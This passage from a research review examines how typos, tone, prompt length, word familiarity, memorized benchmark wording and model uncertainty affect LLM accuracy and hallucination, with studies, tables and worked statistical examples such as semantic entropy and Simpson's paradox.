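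*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and open models on six sets of multiple-choice questions, including TruthfulQA. Some tests introduced typos, extra spaces, and split or merged words, and others used paraphrases written by GPT-4o. An LLM judge and, for a smaller sample, three experts checked whether the altered questions could still be answered. All the crucial information was kept in 99.8% of the checked cases. The table shows how much accuracy fell with the most harmful change of each kind.

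| Model | Typos, spacing and similar changes | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3% | 5.7% |
| Qwen3, 32 billion parameters | 7.5% | 0.5% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 9.4% | 0.0% |

Untidy text did more harm than different wording, and larger models were affected too. But these are worst cases, because Romanou and colleagues used the most damaging change on each benchmark. Typos alone lowered Claude Opus 4.5's MMLU score by only about 2%. GPT-5 might also have done better at a higher reasoning setting. The models had to choose from fixed options, so their errors were wrong choices rather than invented facts.

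*Brittlebench* found that more typos did more harm, but the performance drops it measured are well below some older figures. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) cites earlier research in which small changes such as typos and grammatical errors lowered performance by roughly 20% to 33%. It predicts that people without lawyers will get worse answers to legal questions than benchmark scores suggest, partly because they write less carefully.

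Studies in other languages suggest that the kind of typo matters. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Japanese LLMs to IME-Related and Typographical Errors* (2026), average accuracy was 0.609 on clean questions and fell most clearly when typos replaced characters with wrong ones. Using full-width characters, which look different but keep the same letters and digits, changed accuracy by only 0.001. Typos seem to lower accuracy by obscuring what the user meant rather than by making the prompt untidy.

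*Quantifying and Mitigating Korean Jamo-Level Typographical Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2026) likewise reports that errors in the letters that make up Korean syllables lowered accuracy more than missing spaces did, even in Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters. When the researchers repeated the tests on smaller models with different random seeds, average accuracy moved by at most 0.07 percentage points, so chance is unlikely to explain a sizeable average drop.

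The effect of typos also depends on the type of question. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (2025) found that, across several languages, typos reduced performance most on tasks that required reasoning or a written answer instead of a choice. *LANTERN* (2026) found that typos steadily lowered the accuracy of small models on MMLU, but had little effect on the harder MMLU-Pro and no clear effect on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. *LANTERN* suggests that the difficulty of GPQA outweighs the effect of typos. Small models may also score so close to chance on GPQA that typos can barely lower their accuracy.

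*Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors* (2025) used only questions that each model answered correctly without typos, so it can't show the overall effect of typos. Larger models kept more of their correct answers as the number of typos rose from 1 to 16.

Researchers testing factual accuracy have paid less attention to grammar and fluency. In *Lost in Translation*, Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026) created about 191,000 variants of real writing requests at different levels of English fluency and gave them to 34 open models. The models' replies mirrored the vocabulary and style of the requests but not their misspellings. The least fluent requests also received noticeably worse replies. This matters to people who write in a second language, but the study measured the quality of writing, and a well-written reply can still contain false statements.

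### Politeness

*Mind Your Tone* (Dobariya and Kumar, 2025) tested GPT-4o on 50 multiple-choice questions, each written in five tones that left the facts unchanged. Accuracy was 80.8% for very polite questions and 84.8% for very rude ones, a difference of two questions out of 50. Since 80.8% of 50 isn't a whole number, the figures must be averages over several runs. Repeated runs reduce the effect of random sampling, but they can't show whether the result would hold for other questions.

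*Does Tone Change the Answer?* (2025) found the opposite tendency. In 27 of 36 comparisons across GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 4 Scout, accuracy was higher with a neutral or very polite tone than with a very rude one. In professional law, for example, Llama's accuracy was 1.93% higher with neutral questions than with very rude ones. Few of the differences were statistically significant, and none of Gemini's were. The count of 27 is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the neutral and very polite results are compared with the same very rude ones.

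Changing a prompt's tone is unlikely to be a useful way to reduce errors, because the effects are so small and inconsistent. It may also not be a good way to test the effect of clarity, since a rude question can be clear.

### Gains and losses in each trial

These studies differ in whether they could detect both gains and losses.

| Study | What changed | How it treats gains and losses |
|---|---|---|
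| *No One Size Fits All* | Rewritten questions | Both affect the average score, with no separate counts |
| Watson and colleagues, six answers per question | Different wordings | Both affect the average accuracy |
| Watson and colleagues, plain rewriting | Rewritten questions | Counts both, but only for HalluciBot's predictions |
| Watson and colleagues, guided rewriting | Questions rated risky | Counts only predicted gains |
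| Romanou and colleagues | Typos, spacing and paraphrases | Both affect average accuracy and a measure of how often correctness changes |
| Japanese, Korean and multilingual typo studies, and *LANTERN* | Typos | Both affect the average accuracy |
| *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors* | Typos | Only losses are possible |
| Dobariya and Kumar; *Does Tone Change the Answer?* | Tone | Both affect the average accuracy |

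Sadi and colleagues went further with the 97 losses and 20 gains they counted after removing details from questions. They applied McNemar's test, which ignores the 352 pairs of answers that didn't change and checks whether the other 117 are more lopsided than chance would allow:

$$\frac{(|97 - 20| - 1)^2}{97 + 20} \approx 49.4$$

If changes were equally likely in either direction, this figure would exceed 3.84 only about 5% of the time. The figure can't be calculated for the paraphrases in QueryBandits because the paper reports only the net change.

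## Prompt length and familiar wording as rival explanations

Rewriting a prompt almost always changes its length. "Who owned the ships in the Boston Tea Party?" has 9 words, and the question that Rawte and colleagues recommend instead has 12. Methods that tell a model to expand a question or define its terms usually add many more words. A rewrite may also replace rare words with common ones, or bring the prompt closer to text the model saw in training. Any of these changes could improve an answer, even if the new prompt is no easier to understand.

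Extra words in a prompt can help or harm. "Tell me about Tesla" could be a request about the company, its cars or its shares, and the longer "Summarize Tesla's 2024 Q4 earnings call in 5 bullets" rules out most of those meanings. But starting a request to define mitosis with "In my blue notebook from last summer's trip to Italy" adds words without narrowing the request. *What Makes a Good Query?* uses these examples in its instructions to GPT-4o for labeling questions. It calls the notebook and the trip "excessive details". This feature had an odds ratio of 1.28 for a riskier label, but GPT-4o found it in only 7,141 questions, and too few of those had close counterparts without it for an adjusted estimate.

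### Why longer questions looked safer

The same study's two results on length seem to conflict. Over all 369,837 questions, longer ones had lower risk, with an odds ratio of 0.81, but among open-ended questions, which came with no passage or answer options, the share labelled "risky" rose with length.

The likely explanation is that "length" includes any passage supplied with the question. Long prompts therefore often contained the answer. Only 8% of the questions with a passage were risky, compared with 45% of the open-ended ones. The invented counts below show how this can reverse a trend.

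| Kind of question | Short prompts: risky | Long prompts: risky |
|---|---|---|
| With a passage | 8 of 100 (8%) | 72 of 900 (8%) |
| Open-ended | 360 of 900 (40%) | 60 of 100 (60%) |
| All | 368 of 1,000 (37%) | 132 of 1,000 (13%) |

In this example, a longer prompt doesn't change the risk for questions with a passage and raises it for open-ended questions. Long prompts still look much safer overall because 90% of them have a passage, compared with 10% of short ones. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox.

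Watson and colleagues suggest that longer and more structured questions do better because they provide helpful context. That is plausible when the added text is a passage containing the answer, but it doesn't establish whether adding words helps when there is no passage. Combining these two kinds of prompt might also explain the odd finding that a higher number of clauses was associated with lower risk (an odds ratio of 0.77), while having several subordinate clauses was associated with higher risk.

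The rise among open-ended questions also doesn't prove that extra words do harm. About four-fifths of those questions came from two datasets, TriviaQA and HotpotQA, and HotpotQA's multi-fact questions are probably both longer and harder than ordinary trivia. Separating the questions by type removes the differences between types, but longer questions may still be harder within the open-ended group.

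### Lengthening a prompt without changing the task

Researchers can avoid this problem by padding a single question. Levy, Jacoby and Goldberg (2024), in *Same Task, More Tokens*, gave five models true-or-false questions that required combining two facts. For example, if Julie is younger than Julian and Samantha is younger than Julie, is Samantha younger than Julian? When they padded the prompts to about 3,000 tokens, average accuracy fell from 92% to 68%.

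Accuracy fell even when the padding only repeated the paragraphs that held the two facts, so distraction can't fully explain the drop. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 lost less accuracy with this padding than with irrelevant text. But Levy and colleagues counted "I don't know" as a wrong answer, and the models more often failed to answer as prompts grew longer, so some of the drop is abstention rather than hallucination.

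Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, went further in removing distraction. They inserted essays, blank spaces or masked tokens between the information a model needed and the question about it. A model can't attend to masked tokens, so it works from the same words as before, only further apart. With 30,000 masked tokens, accuracy on MMLU fell from 62.8% to 41.7% for an eight-billion-parameter Llama model and from 53.8% to 42.0% for a seven-billion-parameter Mistral model.

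The Llama model could still retrieve the question. In the version with essays, it could recite 970 of 1,000 MMLU problems word for word, but its accuracy dropped by 24.2%. Larger commercial models were much less affected. With 30,000 blank spaces, GPT-4o lost 1.0 percentage point on MMLU and 7.0 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, while Gemini 2.0 gained 6.2 points on GSM8K.

More recent models still have the problem to some degree. Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026), in *Reasoning Shift*, put a long excerpt from Shakespeare's plays before problems from a mathematics olympiad set and GPQA.

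| Model | Olympiad problems: alone / after Shakespeare | GPQA: alone / after Shakespeare | Change in reasoning length, olympiad problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, 27 billion parameters | 74.5% / 67.8% | 85.1% / 82.1% | −43% |
| Gemma 4, 31 billion parameters | 72.7% / 67.0% | 84.1% / 82.6% | −32% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 73.8% / 64.0% | 78.3% / 57.6% | −51% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 82.8% / 80.3% | 89.6% / 89.6% | −14% |
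| Kimi K2 Thinking | 74.8% / 70.8% | 81.6% / 78.0% | −21% |

All five models produced less reasoning after the irrelevant text. When Rodionov and colleagues read the reasoning of an earlier model, Qwen3-32B, they found no sign that it had misunderstood the task. The reasoning included only a brief note that the Shakespeare was irrelevant. The model reached its first candidate answer after about 12% less text than usual, but the text after that answer, where it would normally check its work, was 36% shorter.

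To test whether padding itself makes a model end its reasoning sooner, researchers cut the last 64 tokens from nearly finished reasoning and let the model write 64 new ones. The model ended its reasoning in 21% of cases with no padding, 26% with 128 tokens of padding and 46% with 16,000. So a longer prompt can lead to worse answers even when the model understands the question, because the model checks its reasoning less.

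The effect of prompt length on rephrasing depends on how much text the rewrite adds. In the tests by Levy and colleagues, accuracy fell most clearly beyond 500 tokens, so three extra words in a question about the Tea Party are very unlikely to matter through length alone. Adding several paragraphs of definitions might matter, since a few hundred tokens of irrelevant text shortened Qwen3.5's reasoning by 18% on one set of mathematics problems. However, the accuracy losses in a follow-up test were mostly on medium and hard problems, so a longer prompt may not reduce accuracy on a simple factual question.

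These experiments measured wrong answers to problems, and most such errors are not invented facts. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) measured invention directly by asking models about things that didn't exist in the documents they had been given. With 32,000 tokens of documents, 17 of 35 models made up answers to more than a quarter of these questions. With 200,000 tokens, every model tested did so at least 10% of the time. The lowest rate at that length was Qwen3 Next's, which had risen from 7.0% to 10.3%. Most models got worse as the documents grew, though a few improved. But more documents also contain more names and figures that a model could mistake for an answer, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of length.

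### The length of the answer

A new wording can also change how much the model writes. The model may answer "Who owned the ships in the Boston Tea Party?" with a paragraph about three ships, while it can answer the question of who owned the Dartmouth with one name. A longer answer contains more claims, any of which can be false.

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, asked GPT-4o for biographies of 183 people and changed only the requested length. They split each answer into single claims and checked them against Wikipedia and then Google. They found support for 94.5% of the claims at 100 words, 92.2% at 200 words and 90.5% at 500 words.

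The number of false claims rises much faster than these percentages. If a 100-word biography makes 20 claims and a 500-word one makes 100, the first contains about one false claim and the second nine or ten. A study that counts false statements per answer could therefore report a large improvement from a prompt that only made the answers shorter.

Zhao and colleagues also looked for the reason. To test whether an early mistake leads to others, they changed a fact in the first sentence of each biography, such as a birth date, and had GPT-4o continue from there. About 91% of the later claims were true whether or not the opening had been altered, so early errors caused few later ones. Having already written a lot did not by itself make the model less accurate either. Accuracy fell more when it kept writing about one subject than when it moved between several, which suggests that it was running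 out of facts it could recall reliably.

Asking for a short answer isn't a reliable solution, though. In *Phare*, Le Jeune, Malézieux and colleagues (2025) compared neutral instructions with instructions such as "Answer the question briefly" on 17 models. Some questions came from satirical articles, such as which country planned to send elite units to secure French institutions if the Rassemblement National won the elections. One model answered that Italy would send Carabinieri under a secret agreement. Instructions to be brief lowered resistance to misinformation by up to 20%, and the effect was statistically significant in 11 models.

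The two findings are compatible. A model writing 100 words about a real subject can stick to the best-known facts. But when a question rests on a falsehood, the model should explain what is wrong with it, and a few words may not leave room for that. Le Jeune and colleagues suggest this as a possible reason for their result. A test of rephrasing should therefore keep the requested answer length constant, or at least report both the number of claims and the share that are false.

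### Common and rare words

Familiar wording is another rival explanation. Common words appear in far more contexts in a model's training data than rare ones, so the model may handle them better even when they make a sentence no clearer. ReLLM, a 2024 method, builds on this idea by replacing rare words in a prompt with common ones.

Lu, Z.L. and colleagues (2026), in *Adam's Law*, tested the idea more directly. They estimate how common a sentence's wording is by taking the geometric mean of its words' frequencies:

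$$\text{sentence frequency} = \left( \prod_{k=1}^{K} \text{frequency of word } k \right)^{1/K}$$

Suppose the words in a three-word sentence make up 1 in 100, 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000 words of ordinary text. Its sentence frequency is 1 in 1,000. Replacing the last word with one that makes up 1 in 10 million lowers it to 1 in 10,000. This measure ignores word order, unlike perplexity, which takes the preceding words into account.

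GPT-4o mini wrote ten versions of each GSM8K problem in common words and ten in rare ones. Lu and colleagues took the highest- and lowest-frequency versions of each problem and kept the pair only if three annotators agreed that both meant the same as the original. The two sets in the remaining 738 pairs averaged 25.9 and 25.3 words, so length can't explain a difference between them.

| Model | Rare wording | Common wording |
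|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 60.7% | 68.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 63.6% | 71.5% |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion parameters | 80.5% | 88.8% |

A gain of eight points at equal length is the strongest evidence here that familiar words help, but it calls for caution because the scores are low for GSM8K. Faghih and colleagues measured 94% for GPT-4o on this benchmark and 78% for a much smaller and older Llama model, so something about the problems or the grading in *Adam's Law* seems to have made the test unusually hard.

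Lu and colleagues also write that each model solved every problem in common wording that it had solved in rare wording. For GPT-4o mini, that means switching to common wording gained 59 correct answers and lost none. Other experiments that counted changes in both directions found many losses, even with paraphrases that people had checked. A result this one-sided would be surprising even if common wording is better.

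The comparison also doesn't separate familiarity from simplicity. GPT-4o mini had instructions to use "more common, simpler words" in one set and "less common, more complex words" in the other. Both sets were extreme, so some of the gap may reflect harm from strange vocabulary that few users would type. In *What Makes a Good Query?*, rare words had little association with hallucination when the other features stayed the same.

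Rare words often come with rare subjects, so a correlation between vocabulary and hallucination may be due to the subject rather than the wording. *PhantomBench* (2026) reviews earlier research showing that models invent more about a concept the less often it appears in their training data. A question about rhabdomyolysis, a breakdown of muscle tissue, contains a rare word because the condition is rare. Calling it "muscle breakdown" would make the question more familiar but less precise, and wouldn't give the model any more knowledge of the condition.

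### Memorized questions

A model may also recognize a whole question from its training data. Cho and colleagues suggested this when their rewriting program rarely improved on the original benchmark questions. If so, the original wording would have an advantage unrelated to clarity.

Several studies found that benchmark scores fall when questions are reworded. In *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025), 28 of 34 models did worse on paraphrased MMLU questions than on the originals, and only one did better. Navarro Carranza (2025) found in *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* that two seven-billion-parameter models also scored lower on paraphrased ARC science questions.

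Memorization would cause a drop like this, but so would flawed paraphrases. If memorization is responsible, the drop should be bigger on older benchmarks, which have had longer to spread. *On Robustness and Reliability* found a tendency in that direction, with a correlation of −0.33 between a benchmark's release date and the number of models that did better on its original wording. With only six benchmarks, the correlation was not statistically significant.

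*Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) looked for signs of memorization in each subject. GPT-4o rewrote 100 MMLU questions twice, once as a paraphrase and once by describing the main people or things instead of naming them. Across six models, the second rewrite lowered average accuracy most in law and ethics, which were also among the subjects whose questions the researchers most often found online. This is consistent with memorization, but the second rewrite makes questions harder even for a model that has never seen the originals, because the model must first work out who or what each description refers to. With about 17 questions per subject, one or two unusually difficult rewrites could also change which subjects show the largest drops.

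The results from Faghih and colleagues suggest that memorized wording explains only a small part of the accuracy lost when a problem is reworded. On GSM8K, all 13 models scored lower on average over the different wordings than on the original, by 3.3 to 6.4 percentage points. If a model had solved a problem only by recognizing it, it should fail on most of the paraphrases. But when they took each model's most common answer across the wordings, the loss mostly shrank. For GPT-4.1 it fell from 4.3 points to 0.4, and GPT-3.5's most common answers were slightly more accurate than its original ones.

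Failures were therefore typically limited to one or two wordings out of several. Some of those wordings may have been among the few paraphrases that changed the question's meaning. Taking the most common of several answers also tends to raise accuracy by itself, and this gain could hide some memorization. Recognition of the published wording can't explain the cases where a model got that wording wrong and a new paraphrase right.

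### Wahle and colleagues' controls

*Paraphrase Types Elicit Prompt Engineering Capabilities* (Wahle, Ruas and colleagues, 2024) is the largest attempt to control for both length and familiarity. The researchers used a fine-tuned GPT-3.5 to rewrite the instructions for 120 tasks, such as summarizing an article or labelling the emotion in a tweet. It rewrote each one with 26 types of change, covering vocabulary, grammar, word forms and the arrangement of sentences. Five open models then carried out the tasks, which gave 3.24 million combinations of prompt and example.

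The headline gains, such as 5.5% for the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 and 13.4% for Gemma, are potential gains, calculated only from the paraphrases that beat the original. Suppose the original instruction scores 0.5 and four paraphrases score 0.4, 0.45, 0.55 and 0.6. The paraphrases average 0.5, so rewording made no difference overall. But the median of the two better ones is 0.575, so this method would give a gain of 0.075. The results are more balanced when losses are counted too, with a median gain of 1.16% and a median loss of 0.87%.

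Wahle and colleagues then checked whether other properties of the paraphrases could explain the differences.

| Control | How they measured it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Difference in the number of tokens from the original | Average correlation with score of 0.02 |
| Changed vocabulary | Share of words that the two versions don't have in common | Average correlation with score of 0.02 |
| Closeness to training data | Word overlap with the most similar text in a 350-billion-token collection of web pages | Most high-scoring paraphrases were no closer than the original |

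The length result has two weaknesses. The measure ignores direction, so a paraphrase that is ten tokens longer counts the same as one that is ten tokens shorter. If longer instructions did better and shorter ones did worse, the effects could cancel out and leave a correlation near zero. The printed correlations also cover only one model, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3. They range from −0.06 to 0.14 across the 24 task types, and the highest is for question answering.

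Wahle and colleagues also say they controlled for variety of vocabulary. But their four measures of it describe the models' answers, so these measures can't rule out an effect of variety in the prompt.

The control for familiarity has a different weakness, which is that few of the prompts had a close match in the web collection, so there was little variation to study. The collection also only approximates the models' training data, since developers add other material, including published instruction sets like the one these tasks came from. The result is evidence against the idea that a paraphrase works because it resembles a particular web page, but the control doesn't test whether common words help.

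Some of the successful paraphrases add information, which none of the controls can detect. In one, inserting the word "concise" into an instruction to write a headline raised the ROUGE-L score from 0.60 to 0.78. Another changed "Determine how people feel about this text" to an instruction to decide whether the sentiment was "positive, negative, or neutral", which barely changes the length but specifies the allowed answers. ROUGE-L measures overlap with a reference answer, so an instruction that produces the right format can raise the score without making the answer truer.

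### How to tell the explanations apart

Length is the easiest factor to isolate for a single question, because several versions can have the same number of words.

| Version | Words | What differs from the original |
|---|---|---|
| "Who owned the ships in the Boston Tea Party?" | 9 | – |
| "Please answer this: who owned the ships in the Boston Tea Party?" | 12 | Neutral padding |
| "Who were the owners of the ships in the Boston Tea Party?" | 12 | Wording and length |
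| "Which American merchant owned the ship Dartmouth in the Boston Tea Party?" | 12 | Wording, length and information |

If the padded version improved the answers as much as the others, length alone could explain the improvement. If the third version did better than the second, the wording must have mattered, and any further gain from the fourth would come from the clue or the narrower question. The experiment would need many questions, and many answers to each version, because the result for a single question could depend on an accident of phrasing.

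Familiar vocabulary needs a separate control, because clear sentences tend to use common words. "The horse raced past the barn fell" is hard to understand although its words are ordinary. Researchers could compare sentences like this with plainer versions made from equally common words, so that any difference in hallucination would have to come from structure. They could also swap in rarer synonyms while keeping the structure the same.

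To rule out memorized questions, researchers need to write new questions about facts old enough that the models could have learned them in training. They should also write both the clear and the unclear version themselves, because otherwise only one version will have been online for years.

Calderon and colleagues came close to this design with their questions about facts from Wikipedia, and found that phrasing made no significant difference. If familiar wording were a major cause of correct answers, the models should have done better on the questions that stuck to the source text, which they had probably seen in training.

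## The model's own uncertainty as a rival explanation

A model may answer one wording of a question wrongly and another correctly even if neither wording is clearer, longer or more familiar. This happens easily when the model barely favours one answer. Suppose a model asked who owned the Eleanor gives the correct answer, John Rowe, a probability of 0.48 and Francis Rotch 0.52. Almost any change to the prompt could put Rowe ahead. If the model gives Rowe 0.97, few changes will alter its answer.

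Near ties also produce many errors. If two incompatible answers each have a probability of about one half, the model will be right at most about half the time. It will therefore hallucinate more on such questions, and be more sensitive to their wording, than on questions where it strongly favours the right answer. Patchy knowledge of the subject could explain both, in which case a clearer question wouldn't help.

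There is some evidence for each half of this argument. A survey, *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025), cites research in which models hallucinated more when their confidence was low. *ProSA* (2024) found that the more confident a model was about a question, the less its answer depended on the prompt. It measured confidence as the probability of the model's top option on a multiple-choice test of common sense. In *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025), strong models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini answered nearly all rewordings of a yes-or-no question the same way, while Llama 3.1's answers were closer to an even split. A model that gave yes and no nearly equal probability would produce that split, but so would a model that misunderstood some of the wordings.

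A model's confidence is also an imperfect guide to whether it will keep its answer. *Confidence in the Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2024) reports that models told to think again usually kept answers with a high token probability, but could still easily change answers with a probability of around 0.9. But telling a model to think again may suggest that its first answer was wrong, so this doesn't test the effect of wording alone.

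### How a useless rephrasing "repairs" 88 answers

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions, and rephrasing a question doesn't change the model's chance of getting it right. That chance is 0.95 for each of 600 questions, 0.5 for each of another 200 and 0.05 for each of the remaining 200. A researcher asks each question once, then asks a rephrased version. The table gives the expected results.

| Questions | Chance of a right answer | Right at first | Wrong at first | Wrong, then right | Right, then wrong |
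|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 0.95 | 570 | 30 | 28.5 | 28.5 |
| 200 | 0.5 | 100 | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| 200 | 0.05 | 10 | 190 | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| 1,000 | – | 680 | 320 | 88 | 88 |

If a rephrasing has no effect, a model might get 680 of 1,000 questions right both before and after it, but not the same 680. A researcher who retests only the 320 failures would see 88 of them turn right and report a success rate of 27.5%, but would miss the 88 answers that went from right to wrong.

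Repeated attempts strengthen the illusion that rephrasing helps. If the researcher tries five rephrasings of each failed question and counts the question as repaired if any of them works, the expected number of repairs rises to 170, or 53%. Users do something similar when they reword a question until the answer looks right and then credit the last wording.

Retesting only the successes, as Yu and colleagues did with their trained paraphraser, has the opposite bias. In this example, rephrasing would appear to turn 13% of the 680 successes into failures. Applying the QueryBandits trial's filter to this example would also raise the share of near ties among the questions from 20% to 38%.

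In the example, sensitivity to wording is also correlated with error. The model initially got half of the 176 questions whose result changed wrong, compared with 28% of the other 824. A researcher could easily conclude that this sensitivity leads to hallucination, even though no wording in the example is better than any other.

One remedy is to retest every question and count changes in both directions. Another is to ask the failed questions again in their original wording. If the model samples its answers at random, it will also answer about 88 of the 320 correctly in this control, and only correct answers beyond that number are evidence that the new wording helps.

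### Why taking the likeliest token doesn't solve the problem

Many researchers have the model always pick the most likely token instead of sampling at random. The same prompt should then always produce the same answer, so asking the failed questions again will repair none of them. If a rephrasing then repairs 88, the rephrasing seems to be the cause.

But a rephrasing also shifts the probabilities, and a small shift can reverse a near tie. Yang, Chen and Pitas (2024), in *Just rephrase it!*, prove that rephrasing can reproduce the effect of random sampling. Suppose a model is choosing between answers A and B. Let *p* be the probability of A, averaging out the effects of wording, and let *d* = ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) be A's lead over B. Each rephrasing adds a random shift ε to the lead, and the model picks A whenever the total is above zero. If the shifts follow a logistic distribution, a bell-shaped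 curve, with centre 0 and scale 1, then

$$\Pr(d + \varepsilon > 0) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-d}} = p$$

So an answer with a probability of 0.55 is the model's output for 55% of rephrasings, and one with a probability of 0.95 for 95%, although the model never samples at random. If the shifts are half as large, the figures become 60% and 99.7%, so the confident answer hardly ever changes, but the 0.55 answer still changes on 40% of rephrasings.

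The proof covers only two possible answers and assumes a particular size of shift. Yang and colleagues checked the shape of the distribution for Mistral 7B, a small open model, and found it roughly logistic. They acknowledge that the size is generally unknown, but the argument holds as long as some rephrasings shift the lead by more than the margin in a near tie. Faghih and colleagues' results fit this account, because GPT-4.1's grades varied between wordings even without random sampling.

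Repeating the original question is therefore a poor control when random sampling is turned off. A better control is a second rephrasing that changes the question as much as the first but doesn't make it clearer.

### Measuring uncertainty by repetition

If a model's answers vary most when it is unsure, the variation can serve as a warning. The best-known method of this kind comes from Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*. It doesn't use rephrasing at all:

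1. The model answers the same question ten times, with random sampling.
2. A second model groups the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each entails the other.
3. A program calculates the entropy of the groups, which is higher when the answers are more evenly spread over more groups.

If *P(c)* is the share of answers in group *c*, the entropy in bits is

$$\text{SE} = -\sum_c P(c) \log_2 P(c)$$

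Suppose that six of ten answers name the Rotch family as the Dartmouth's owners in different wordings, three name a British company and one names John Rowe. The semantic entropy is 1.30 bits. It would be 0 if all ten meant the same thing. Counting ten differently worded answers as ten different answers would give 3.32 bits, even if they all named the Rotches.

Researchers usually score such methods by AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect method scores 1. Across six Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral models and five sets of questions, semantic entropy averaged 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy calculated from the exact wording of the answers.

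The prompt stayed the same throughout, so differences in wording can't explain the spread of answers. Farquhar and colleagues mention rephrasing only as a possible extension. Their results suggest that many errors come from questions on which the model is unsure, which must be true for the near-tie argument to hold.

The results from Farquhar and colleagues don't show why the model was unsure. They withheld the passages that came with some of the questions to make the tests harder. People had written the SQuAD questions about particular passages, so without those passages some questions may have become ambiguous as well as difficult.

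Semantic entropy is designed to detect errors that change arbitrarily between attempts, which Farquhar and colleagues call confabulations. For example, a model asked for the target of the drug sotorasib sometimes named the right mutation, KRAS G12C, and sometimes the wrong one, G12D. Errors that a model makes every time, such as calling the Tea Party ships British in all ten answers, get a score of 0, which makes them look reliable.

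*When Do Supervised UQ Ensembles Improve LLM Hallucination Detection?* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.84 for semantic entropy on SimpleQA but only 0.67 on DROP and HotpotQA, two sets of questions that often require several steps. On SimpleQA, the average token uncertainty in a single answer also scored 0.84, so sampling several answers isn't always necessary if the model's token probabilities are available.

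### Measuring uncertainty by rephrasing

Yang and colleagues designed their method for closed models that don't show users probabilities. A model rewrites a multiple-choice question ten times and answers each version. The most common answer becomes the prediction, and its share of the ten answers becomes the confidence score. With only three versions, two answers of "Athens" and one of "Paris" would give a prediction of Athens with 67% confidence.

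They compared four kinds of rewriting, from replacing words with synonyms to "expansion", which makes a question longer and adds context. The table shows the results for expansion on ARC-Challenge and the AUROC from repeating the original question with random sampling.

| Model | Right, original question | Right, most common answer after expansion | AUROC, repetition | AUROC, expansion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
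| Mistral, 7 billion parameters | 74.2% | 60.2% | 0.60 | 0.85 |
| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 48.3% | 37.3% | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| Llama 2, 13 billion parameters | 50.8% | 44.1% | 0.75 | 0.78 |

Rephrasing was useful for identifying wrong answers but not for correcting them. Across three models, three sets of questions and four kinds of rewriting, the most common answer was less accurate than the answer to the original question in 34 of the 36 combinations. In the other two, accuracy rose by one percentage point.

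Some rewrites probably changed the question. One original question asks which part of the digestive system first causes chemical changes to food, and the right option is saliva in the mouth. The expanded version adds "through enzyme secretion", which points towards two wrong options that mention enzymes. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that rephrasing may destroy the meaning of some questions.

The drop in accuracy also makes it harder to compare rephrasing with other measures. Rephrasing had a higher AUROC than the model's own token probabilities in all nine combinations of model and question set. But token probabilities did better in seven of the nine on the Brier score, which takes both accuracy and confidence into account.

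Mistral's results don't fit the simplest version of the near-tie argument. Repeating a question helped little in predicting whether Mistral's answer was right, but rephrasing it helped a lot. The model may have been very confident in its answer to each wording, even when those answers differed. Large shifts in answer probabilities between wordings could produce this pattern even if no wording was clearer, as could rewrites that changed the question's meaning. A model's confidence on one wording can therefore make its answer seem less dependent on that wording than it is.

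Later methods vary the prompt in other ways. *Graph-based Confidence Calibration for Large Language Models* (2024) has GPT-4 write several versions of a question, pools the answers and uses the pool to predict whether each answer is correct. *Black-Box Hallucination Detection via Consistency Under the Uncertain Expression* (2025) adds expressions of certainty or doubt to the prompt and checks whether the answer stays the same. *Uncertainty-o* (2025) extends the idea to models that handle images and other media, then gives the model its first answer and an uncertainty score so it can revise the answer. Varying the prompt only produces the score, so any improvement in the answer comes from the revision.

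### Dividing uncertainty into ambiguity and missing knowledge

A spread of answers doesn't tell the user what to do about it. If the question is ambiguous, a more specific wording could help. If the model lacks the fact, the user needs to look it up. Hou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling*, try to separate these causes. A model writes several clarifications of the question, then answers each one repeatedly. If *q*ₖ is the distribution of answers to clarification *k*, *q̄* is the average of these distributions, and *H* is entropy, then

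$$H(\bar q) = \underbrace{H(\bar q) - \operatorname{mean}_k H(q_k)}_{\text{ambiguity}} + \underbrace{\operatorname{mean}_k H(q_k)}_{\text{missing knowledge}}$$

The ambiguity part measures how much the answers differ between clarifications. The other part measures how much the answers still vary after each clarification, and Hou and colleagues attribute this remaining variation mainly to missing knowledge.

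The table uses the earlier question about the snake in The Jungle Book, with two equally likely clarifications, one for the 1967 film (Holloway) and one for the 2016 film (Johansson). Its last three columns are in bits.

| What the model knows | Answers for 1967 | Answers for 2016 | Total | Ambiguity | Missing knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both films | Holloway 100% | Johansson 100% | 1 | 1 | 0 |
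| Both films, less firmly | Holloway 90%, Johansson 10% | Holloway 10%, Johansson 90% | 1 | 0.53 | 0.47 |
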